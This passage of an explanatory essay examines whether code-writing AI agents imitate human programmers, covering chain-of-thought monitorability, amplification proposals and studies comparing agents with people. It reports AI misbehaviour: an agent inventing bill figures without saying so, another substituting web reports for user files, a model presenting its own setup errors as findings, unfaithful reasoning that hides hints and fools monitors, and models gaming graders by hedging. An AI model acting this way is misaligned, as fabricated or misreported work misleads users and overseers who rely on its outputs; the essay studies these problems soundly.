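Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training for models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had compressed it. The extra training restored much of the lost information, and it also helped models that didn't have this problem. Another option is to use a smaller model that writes more. Инк reports that OpenAI found such a model could sometimes match a stronger one that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, which a company with millions of users would have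 to pay for.

### More prose doesn't always help

Losing the written reasoning would matter less if it was misleading, and sometimes it is. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Leaving out the hint doesn't make the whole explanation false, though. Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test for mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

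Exame also reports a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, so the test needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A plausible justification may have made the violations look acceptable. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports a similar concern.

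That result conflicts with *Monitoring Monitorability*, where reading the chain of thought helped. The two tests used different models and situations. The monitor in the British test also came from the same family as the model it was checking, so both models may have had similar blind spots. A sensible precaution is to judge the actions before reading the reasoning, so that the explanation can't influence the first judgement.

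### How much can code make up for?

To total a million invoices with Python, a model has to give Python a program, and the harness can save that program and its output even if the model's chain of thought is empty. When the work is computation on data, people will therefore still be able to see how the model got from the data to the result.

People reading a program will find it harder to see what the model did before writing the first line of code, including whether it had already worked out an answer. Running the program on altered data would still expose an answer typed into the code, but might not expose a search order chosen to favour a particular answer.

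*Code as Agent Harness* makes a similar distinction. It counts programs, tests and logs as code, but not what a person wants or the reasoning inside a model. A program can represent only the parts of these that someone has managed to put into it.

A short statement of assumptions can supply some of what the code leaves out. Gu and colleagues recommend that assistants tell users what they have assumed about the data. For the online seller, one sentence would have been enough: "This counts units returned, not different products." The seller can check that sentence against the question, and someone who reads Python can check it against the code. It would be useful even if it didn't describe how the model made its decision, because whether it is true depends on what the program does.

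No statement of this kind can establish what a model intended. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, divides oversight into auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The messages, labels and code may be enough to investigate a wrong refund count. If an agent has deleted a customer's records, the code will show which command deleted them. But the company also needs to know whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or ignored it, because it might respond to a misunderstanding by writing clearer instructions, but take the agent out of use if it ignored one.

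## Can writing code count as imitating a human?

Writing code can count as imitating a human if that means writing what a competent programmer might write in the same situation. People write short programs to process texts that are too long to read, so a model has examples to copy. The claim is weaker when the program makes thousands of sub-calls, and weaker still when developers reward the model for correct answers, because no person has demonstrated the resulting behavior.

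### The argument from human capacity

The argument against is that an imitation learner needs examples of people doing the task. No person takes in ten million tokens as a whole, so a system that does must have learned to do it some other way.

Ten million tokens is about 7.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute could finish them in 500 hours, or about twelve and a half working weeks, but by the twelfth week they would have forgotten most of the wording they read in the first.

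Those who favor using code accept all this but argue that the task doesn't require it. A shop manager who wants to know how many customer messages contain an order number writes a short loop to count them instead of reading them all. People have published an enormous number of such programs, which a model can imitate.

When the count depends on meaning, the program makes sub-calls, which can each be small. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the running model reads only its "active frame", the text of the subproblem it is working on, and returns only an answer. A person could do any one of these jobs, such as writing the loop or sorting a batch of 50 messages.

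However, the pieces can be large. In their prompt to the root model, Zhang and colleagues give the limit for a sub-call as about 500,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. A person would need about six hours to read that much and couldn't then recall any given sentence. If a program fills its sub-calls to the limit, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

### What "imitation" could mean

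Whether any of this is imitation depends on what the word means, and people use it in at least three ways:

- **Output:** the system produces what a person would type in the same situation.
- **Method:** the system gets to its output in the way a person would.
- **Extended judgement:** the system does what a person would do, or would approve of, given far more time, knowledge or help.

Cohen and Hutter's safety argument mainly concerns output, since it depends on what people would do rather than on what happens inside the system.

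### What would a person type?

*Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes one of the simplest forms of output imitation. A household of willing people would view images, videos and other files on a computer and respond at the keyboard. A learner would record everything, work out how the household behaves, and then run many copies of it that think much faster than people. The question is whether enough of these copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

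Nobody in that house could take in ten million tokens at once, but somebody could write a script. They would also recognise the situation a recursive language model (RLM) starts in. The prompt from Zhang and colleagues addresses the reader as a "Recursive Language Model" in its opening line, but the rest could be the instructions a new employee gets with an unfamiliar database.

The person being imitated has to be a programmer, and most people aren't. Keystrokes recorded in the household would also include false starts and second thoughts, whereas models learn from published code, which is mostly finished. Published code therefore gives a model better examples of a good script than of how a person arrives at one.

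A problem about speed came up in the discussion under the post. If 1,000 copies each work 100 times as fast as a person, they do 100,000 days of work in a day, or about 274 years' worth, and the household can see only a small fraction of the inputs they encounter. One commenter worried that training would then favour models of people who had seen only what the household saw. The proposer conceded part of this and dropped the idea that the imitator could learn new skills from a textbook as it went along.

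Code eases the speed problem. In its taxonomy, Ought notes that if a worker decides what to do without opening a pointer, the same decision holds for any data behind it. For example, a worker can find the length of a list by asking whether it is empty and, if it isn't, asking for the length of the remainder and adding 1. These decisions work for every list, and the same is true of a loop. The shop's thousandth file of messages is a new input, but whoever writes the loop is in a familiar situation, so one demonstration covers that file too. This no longer holds when the program prints something unexpected and the root model has to react.

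### A programmer with amnesia

The same discussion turned to how an imitator could learn to write software. In the version debated, real people who hadn't seen most of the imitator's earlier work stepped in whenever it was unsure. The two sides agreed that a perfect imitator of these people would behave like someone trying to write a good program who loses their memory between steps but can review past actions and leave notes. One of them pointed out that such a person can't program as well as someone with a normal memory. The proposer replied that a step could be a large chunk of the program instead of a single character, and that the project could have good comments and documentation.

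In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment from late 2018 that gives some idea of how much memory matters. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on maths puzzles that need code. Each player had ten minutes on a puzzle, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In 48 hours of combined work, the players started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players, who never found a one-line bug that probably contributed to their failure.

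One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read them. The participant made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The experiment leaves open whether notes can replace memory. Forty-eight hours allowed only 288 turns, about seven per puzzle, and the players had little practice at working this way. Goldhaber and Evans also ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Still, the bug is informative because the code contained all the information needed to find it, but the players lacked the understanding that comes from having written the code.

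An RLM's root model has an advantage over the relay players because it usually has its own earlier code in its context window and its data in variables. But its information about the input is limited to what it has printed or stored. A programmer who has spent a week with a data set also has an intuition about it that they never wrote down.

### Does the method have to match?

Once a model has written a program, part of its method automatically matches a person's, because Python runs a loop the same way whoever wrote it. But the model may have chosen that program in a very different way from a person.

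A difference in method matters because two methods can agree on every training example and then disagree on a new one. Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, gives the example of a model that learns to recognise dog breeds from labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. A person would assume that "husky" means a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, but a neural network might just as easily learn that a lot of white in the lower half of the picture means "husky". The two would give the same labels to these photos but different labels to a photo of a husky on grass.

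If a model wrote the snow rule as code, a reader could see at once that it was wrong, which is an advantage over a rule hidden inside a network. But this advantage applies only to the work the code does. In the refund count, each sub-call classifies a message by topic, and it might rely on something as irrelevant as the snow.

### What would a person do with more time or help?

One person could read the ten million tokens in twelve weeks, and a hundred people could read them in a day. People's limited capacity is therefore much less of an obstacle under the extended meaning. But nobody has recorded what such a person or team would conclude about each question, so researchers have to construct what the model is supposed to imitate.

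Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by asking several copies of a weak model easier sub-questions and combining their replies. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for the next round. If all goes well, the final model approximates what a huge team of copies of the person would say.

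Christiano and colleagues intended this to work even when the input is too large for the person to read. One of their test tasks used a list of up to 64 items, each pointing to another item. The question was which item you reach after a given number of steps. To find out where 40 steps lead, the person can ask where 20 steps lead and then where another 20 lead from there, without seeing the list.

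Learning how to split the questions took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per task, compared with tens of millions for learning the tasks directly from correct answers. This supports the reply from code because it suggests that dividing up a problem can be far easier to learn than solving it whole. But all five tasks were artificial, and a short hand-written program replaced the person. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can divide up real questions.

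Iterated amplification also doesn't train the model to imitate the team's method. The model answers in a single step and may work in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. An RLM is closer to a human method, since it divides up the input in readable code every time it runs, but nothing in its design steers it towards the conclusion a patient person would reach.

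Sometimes the knowledge needed to answer a question is itself spread over more data than anyone could read. Paul Christiano's proposal for this case is called "learning the prior", and Barnes explains a simplified version. Software searches for a set of written notes, *Z*, that scores highest on

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

Prior(*Z*) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing any data. P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability that a person who trusts the notes would assign to the correct label *y* for a single item *x*. The sum runs over all the labelled items. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement from samples, so people never have to consider the whole collection.

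Suppose people find the description of a wolf-like dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about snow. The description then starts with a lead of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and wins if the two fit the photos equally well. With 1,000 photos, however, the snow rule could overtake it by giving each correct label 0.7% more probability. The human judgement decides between explanations that fit about equally well, but a modest amount of evidence can outweigh it.

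A program can serve as notes of this kind. A search through a million files might find a rule that nobody would have discovered by reading them, but a person could still read the rule, judge whether it was plausible and apply it to one file at a time. The model would then be imitating what people would do if they had learned from all the data.

Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and one of its open problems, that some knowledge may not fit into text, applies to code as well. Instructions for recognising a husky from individual pixels would be absurdly long, and it is unclear how anyone would write down what a network has learned about protein folding. Barnes suggests that the notes could include a neural network with labelled parts, such as one that detects dogs' ears. People could then use the parts without following how they process pixels. A sub-call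 that detects complaints plays the same role in an RLM's program, and its label may also fail to match what it detects, just as a part labelled "husky" might really detect snow.

### How can anyone search a text they haven't read?

A program finds only what its writer thought to look for. A program that counts refund requests would not report that the broken toasters had all come from one warehouse, but somebody who read all the shop's messages might notice this without being asked about warehouses.

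The obvious remedy is to read first and search later. A program can send each piece of the text to a sub-call with an open question, such as "What is unusual here?", and the root model can then write a second program to follow up on the replies. People work through a large archive in much the same way, and the method requires only one extra pass through the text.

This works less well when two facts matter only in combination. A clause near the start of a huge contract might permit something that a clause near the end forbids, though neither looks odd alone. If a program divides ten million tokens into 500 pieces of 20,000, there are 124,750 pairs, and checking them all would mean reading about five billion tokens, or 500 times the length of the text. A better program would have each sub-call list what its piece permits and forbids, then compare the lists in Python. But somebody would write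 that program only if they already suspected a contradiction.

So the objection holds for kinds of discovery that nobody expected. It counts against the extended meaning, since a person who spent twelve weeks reading might well have noticed them, but not against output imitation, because a human programmer with the same script would miss them too.

### Skills that don't come apart

Dividing up a task doesn't help if the skill it needs can't be divided. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* gives the example of a translator, whose knowledge may be stored in the connections of a large neural network (the brain) rather than in rules they could pass on.

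Christiano accepts a strict version of this argument and credits it to Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety. Through long practice, a person may have learned a method that exists only in their brain and works only on the kind of input they practised on. If each worker sees only a fragment of the input, nobody ever uses the method. Christiano answers that the workers don't need to inherit such skills, because they could work them out again if given the data that the person learned from. He also argues that any knowledge people can state formally, such as calculus, is easy to divide among many workers.

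A program that translates a pile of letters has to divide the pile, but it doesn't have to break the skill of translating into parts. It can pass a whole letter to the model in a sub-call, and the model can then use everything it has learned about translation, whether or not anyone could write it down.

The difficulty remains when a skill applies to something too long for one call. For example, an editor who can tell that a ten-volume series loses focus in the sixth volume has read all the volumes in order, and each one has affected how they read the next. Sub-calls that each receive one volume and a summary of the others are in the same position as the relay players, so the RLM isn't following the editor's method, and there is little reason to expect the same verdict.

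### A programmer or an office?

An RLM that makes thousands of sub-calls looks more like an office, where a manager writes a procedure and clerks carry it out, than like an ordinary programmer, who doesn't have hundreds of assistants to read whatever the program sends them.

Ought considered a similar arrangement for human workers, in which a worker who needs answers from others could write a simple program to combine them when they arrive. But the worker couldn't do any further thinking once the answers were in. Ought preferred to have a fresh worker continue from notes. An RLM uses parts of both approaches. Its loop combines the replies, and the root can then look at the printed results and write more code.

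People also invented offices, which have long handled more paper than any one employee could read. Christiano and colleagues expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, because the copies can work one after another and have no office politics or conflicting preferences. A team of copies also doesn't have to be efficient, because for training it only has to do better than a single copy.

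The comparison with an office has a drawback, though, because an organisation might do something that no individual person would. In an essay published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the assumption that a system made of well-behaved parts will itself behave well. In his example, the parts carry out the steps of an advanced optimisation technique that none of them understands, so none of them can tell whether it serves a good or bad purpose. Ought describes a milder form of the problem, in which every worker acts sensibly on what they can see, but a failure goes unnoticed because nobody sees the whole. As a remedy, it suggests letting workers inspect a record of the entire computation.

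How serious this is depends on what the sub-calls can do. In the refund count, they return labels and a nine-line program does the rest, so one person can read the whole procedure before it runs. In a deeper RLM, the sub-calls write and run their own programs, which nobody has read in advance, so the good behaviour of each call is much weaker evidence that the whole system behaves well.

### Rewards select what works

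A model that learned only from human programs would write roughly what people write. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. The maths model that Feng and colleagues trained improved more from reinforcement learning than from imitation. Even the examples a model imitates may not come from people. For instance, Claude wrote the example programs that taught Qwen3.8-27B to make sub-calls.

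In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter explained that developers would be tempted to use rewards because an imitator has to reproduce human quirks and errors that don't help with the job, while a system trained by reward can ignore them. The proposer answered that the imitator needs to model people only in the situations it will face. This reduces the extra work but doesn't eliminate it.

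Rewards can only be used to select among outputs the model already has some chance of writing, and a model that has learned from people will mostly write what people write. How well this protects against programs people would rarely write depends on how strong the selection is. Suppose an imitator writes *n* programs and software keeps the one that scores best. A program that a person would write with probability *p* can win only if it appears among the *n*, so its chance of winning is at most *np*. With 100 attempts, a program that people would write one time in a million can win at most one time in 10,000.

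But reinforcement learning repeats the selection. If the model learns to write what the first round selected, and selection then starts again from the updated model, the limit rises by another factor of 100. After three rounds it reaches 1, so it no longer rules anything out. Real training takes much smaller steps than this, but many more of them.

The proposer wanted an imitator because people pursue their goals in a "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" way. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to preserve those qualities. Developers can penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, but a strict penalty would also prevent some of the improvement. A developer who relies on the safety of imitation must therefore either accept a less capable model or find out how far the rewards have moved the model from what human programmers do.

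## Do models that write code work the way human programmers do?

Models plan a job much as people do but carry out the steps differently. When researchers compared the two in 2025, AI agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including graphic design, and some made up data when they couldn't read the real data. Newer models make far fewer basic mistakes, but they still tend to settle for their first attempt and miss flaws in their own work.

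### Recording people and agents at the same tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 computer tasks. The tasks covered data analysis, software engineering, routine computation, writing and design. One task was to copy the details from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, and another was to design a company's web page.

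The researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task, which gave 48 human recordings. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI. Four agents also attempted every task, which gave 64 more recordings. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the openly available coding agent OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

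The raw recordings were hard to compare, because a person presses one key at a time while an agent can type a whole file in a single action. So the researchers turned both into lists of steps:

1. Software merged neighbouring key presses and scrolls, which cut the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981. The average agent recording had only 34.
2. It split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for example from a web browser to a code editor.
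3. A language model joined neighbouring pieces that served one purpose, such as widening columns and adding borders in a spreadsheet.
4. The model described the goal of each piece and grouped small goals under larger ones.
5. It matched the steps in one recording with those in another, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

The score for a pair of recordings is the share of all their steps that have a match. Suppose a person takes eight steps and an agent takes six, and six of the person's steps match five of the agent's. Then 11 of the 14 steps have a match, which is 79%.

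### The same plan with different tools

By this measure, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and the matching steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. The 83.0% appears to be a simple average over the five kinds of work. The paper's appendix breaks the comparison down by who was compared with whom:

| Recordings compared | Steps matched |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| A person and an agent, all pairs | 74.6% |
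| A person working without AI and an agent that reached the end | 84.4% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |

So an agent that finished a task followed a person's plan about as closely as another person did. The figures for all agents together are lower, largely because some got stuck partway. The exception was design, where the 72.1% match wasn't significantly better than the 50% the researchers expected by chance, though only two of the tasks involved design.

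The task usually determines the order of the steps, so agreement on order is weaker evidence that models and people work alike than it may seem. For example, nobody can write slides about an analysis before doing the analysis.

Agents and people used very different tools. Agents used code in 93.8% of cases, which corresponds to 60 of the 64 recordings. The exceptions included OpenHands agents that got stuck looking for files before reaching the main work. For the web page, one OpenHands agent drew a picture with a Python image library and the other wrote HTML. People doing design work browsed templates and moved elements around on a canvas. ChatGPT Agent tried Figma, a visual design program, but spent many steps working out how to use it and went back to writing code.

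Wang and colleagues then compared the smaller steps inside each matching step, separating people who had used programs from people who hadn't:

| Agent | Match with people using programs | Match with other people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Manus | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Average | 34.9% | 7.1% |

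All four agents worked more like people who programmed. But one agent raises the first average considerably, and without it that average would be 26.5%.

These results support both answers to the question. An agent that sorts a table in Python and a person who sorts it in Excel have the same goal and get the same table, so they seem to work alike with different tools. But the agents matched only 34.9% of the detailed steps of people who also used programs, so the choice of tool can't be the whole difference. The paper gives no equivalent figure for two people who both program, so we can't tell whether 34.9% is unusually low.

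The study also compared the goals of steps, not the lines of code, so it is better evidence of whether agents share a person's method than of whether a person might have typed the same program. The second kind of imitation matters most to Cohen and Hutter's safety argument.

AI tools are also changing how people work. About a quarter of the human recordings involved them. People who used AI for a single step matched 76.8% of the steps of people working without it. Those who handed over the whole task matched only 40.3%, less than AI agents did, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's output.

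### Checking results and inventing data

Wang and colleagues report that the agents followed a similar plan to people, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points lower. The appendix lists success rates of 84.6% for people and 34.5% to 53.0% for the agents, which give a slightly wider range for the gap.

Engineering, the category closest to a programmer's job, had both the highest share of matching steps (90.0%) and the lowest success rate for agents (25.0%, compared with 91.7% for people). The agents took roughly the same steps as people but often had trouble setting up software, running scripts and starting servers.

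Skilled workers often checked their results partway through by opening a file to see whether it looked right or by going over a calculation. They did this more when they had used a program. Someone running a script sees only the output, not each change as they would when editing a spreadsheet by hand. Most agents also checked that a file existed or looked at its contents, but agents still made wrong calculations in 37.5% of their data analysis attempts. The researchers think these errors came mainly from false assumptions about the instructions, as when an agent grouped entries by date without being asked to.

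People often reread their instructions during a long task, perhaps because they can't remember every detail, but rereading also helps them work out exactly what the next step requires. An agent usually has the instructions in its context window throughout, so it doesn't need to look them up again, but it can still misread them.

The most worrying difference appeared in the task with the bills. One agent couldn't extract the figures from the images, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet. It didn't mention this in its written reasoning. A script of this kind might look like this:

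```python
import pandas as pd

bills = pd.DataFrame({
    "item": ["Lunch", "Taxi", "Tickets", "Dinner", "Coffee"],
    "amount": [48.20, 23.50, 120.00, 86.75, 14.30],
})
bills.to_excel("bills.xlsx")
```

The script runs without an error and produces a tidy spreadsheet. The script resembles a program with a hardcoded answer, except that the model has typed in the data instead of the result. Reading the code wouldn't show whether the figures are genuine, because a model that had copied them correctly from the bills could write the same lines. To check the figures, someone has to compare the spreadsheet with the bills.

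The automatic description of the agent's steps didn't reveal the problem either. It recorded that the agent had created a script "to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", which repeated the instruction instead of describing what the script did.

Another agent had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports to use instead. Those reports were public, so this may have done no harm. If the files had been private, the agent could have analysed the wrong data.

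People had the same difficulty. One freelancer also failed, but gave up after seeing that text-recognition software read the bills badly, rather than producing a false spreadsheet.

Wang and colleagues describe examples of invented data but don't report how common they were. When they gave the agent the steps a person had followed, it looked at the bills one at a time, recorded the figures and combined them correctly. This is only one case, but it suggests that the agent could read the bills and had failed because it chose a poor method.

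### What has changed since 2025

The success rates are for agents that are now well out of date. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, Manus led in October 2025, but only 2.5% of its work was acceptable to a client (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). ChatGPT Agent scored about 1.3% (Futurism, *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*).

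Scores on professional work have risen quickly since then. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested models on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. In January, the best score in any of the three professions was 27.3%. In September, Mercor (2026) reported 68.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a revised version. The revision changed the tasks and the marking, so the difference between the two scores isn't an exact measure of progress.

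Models have also become better at operating ordinary software. OSWorld 2.0 tests long tasks that involve several computer programs (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Current models therefore have less need to write code just to avoid an unfamiliar graphical interface.

Models still use code for visual work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for something impressive to show readers, and it made a film with code. The writer compared the result to the work of a human expert "trying to make a movie with code alone". The film was very good, whereas in 2025 models often seemed to write code for design tasks to compensate for poor vision.

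In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, including planning research and designing graphics (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would require an employee to meet all of them.

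One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows how the problem of checking has changed. In a small experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. These results were real, unlike the figures for the bills, but a careful researcher who saw so many empty answers would have suspected the setup first.

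*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including newer ones. None met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them poor judges of when that output needs revising.

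Epoch's standard is demanding, and part of it is house style, which a new hire would also have to learn. Staff marked the work by hand, so the scores depend on their judgement. Still, the models resemble the 2025 agents more in the weaknesses Hong describes than in their scores. They can complete most of a job but are less good at noticing when a result needs rechecking.

### Comparing the programs themselves

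A program can give the right answer and still be one that no experienced programmer would accept. In a shared project, programmers generally expect new code to reuse existing functions, come with tests and stop with a clear message when something goes wrong.

How much of this to expect depends on the job. An analyst who wants to count refund requests once might write the same short loop as a model, without any tests. A programmer whose shop will run the count every day would probably add a check after each sub-call:

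```python
new_labels = reply.split("\n")
if len(new_labels) != len(messages[i:i + 50]):
    raise ValueError(f"Wrong number of labels in the batch at {i}")
labels += new_labels
```

If a sub-call skips a message, this version stops at the faulty batch, while the original loop would continue. Whether a model writes like a human programmer therefore depends partly on which programmer it is compared with, and on whether the model can infer that the code will have to last.

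FrontierCode, a test from the company Cognition, sets difficult tasks and requires code that meets the standards of working software projects. On its hardest part, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% in June 2026, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. These scores measure how often the models' code met those standards, but not whether the successful programs resembled what people would have written for the same tasks.

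OpenAI's figures for its own research staff point to a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. That software is difficult for people too, so the low figure doesn't mean agents are bad at ordinary programming. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents struggle with software quality and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

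Models differ from people, and from one another, in how they reuse code. In the maths tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B built on its earlier code, while MiniMax-M2.7 tended to start again each time. Large teams of agents can also divide work the way a software company does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a project in which Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 other agents for eight days. They wrote, tested and reviewed code, and produced a working operating system.

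### Exploring unfamiliar data

Before analysing new data, a worker has to find the right files and learn what they contain. The 2025 agents sometimes failed at this stage. Manus couldn't navigate the file folders in one case, but it completed the analysis correctly once a person had collected the files for it. The Technology Policy Institute's *From Simple to Impossible* (2025), a study of AI research assistants, found that Claude models' failure rate on the simplest task had fallen from 76% to 4% in a year. Even so, the best agents couldn't reliably do data-gathering tasks that take a person less than a minute.

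Models now do better at finding the right figures. One test consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This would mean about 91% accuracy per attempt if the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, but the model probably gets some questions right every time and others rarely.

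Models have more trouble with larger collections. AA-Briefcase gives them projects with thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that become clear only by combining several sources.

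In Gu and colleagues' study, one analyst spotted the missing "Nivea Men" brand by looking through the table. A model can print a table just as easily, but it needs a reason to look at the rows its first program left out.

### Where the coding habit comes from

A model can learn to write code from programs people have published, from records of other models at work, and from rewards during training. All three affect how closely the model resembles a human programmer.

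Models learn programming languages, libraries and much of their coding style from published code. Wang and colleagues think this explains why agents program so readily in fields such as engineering, but they note that agents also wrote code for slides and logos. This may be because people have published a huge amount of code and very few recordings of themselves arranging slides. A model trained on that material would learn to favour code even for jobs that most people do by hand.

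A model trained on another model's records picks up that model's habits. Qwen3.8-27B learned to make sub-calls by training on programs that Claude had written, so any resemblance to human programmers came through Claude. Some developers try to prevent this kind of copying, known as distillation, of their own models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built mechanisms against it into its Fable and Mythos 5.1 models.

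Rewards can produce the habit without any demonstration of tool use, as they did in the model that Li, Zou and Liu trained. The model already knew how to program, and the reward greatly increased how often it used that skill.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training can also encourage a model to invent data if it rewards an output merely for existing. For example, if a grader gives one point for a spreadsheet with five plausible rows and nothing for a message that the bills are unreadable, a model that makes up the rows will score higher than one that reports the problem.

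Checking the amounts against the bills would remove most of that advantage. But if an admission and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can't lower the model's score and may occasionally raise it, so the grader has to score an honest admission above a wrong answer. With one point for a right answer, zero for an admission and minus one for a wrong answer, guessing raises the model's average score only if it is right more than half the time.

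A test can reward bad habits in the same way. In July 2026, Mercor found that models were raising their scores by hedging heavily, which it calls "scattergunning". Its revised test no longer gives credit for noncommittal answers. The commentator Zvi makes a related complaint in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, based on his impression as a user rather than on measurement. He considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

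Developers can also train models directly to produce work that looks professional. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it trained the model to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting. Following these conventions makes the work look more like a professional's, but it doesn't show that the model checked the figures as a professional would.

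The tools that developers supply also affect how an agent works. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT Agent searched the web more often than the other agents, and Manus more often asked the user before continuing. For the web page, ChatGPT Agent used a built-in image generator, while Manus used a tool for building websites. Some of what looks like a model's own way of working therefore comes from its harness, which a developer can change without retraining the model.
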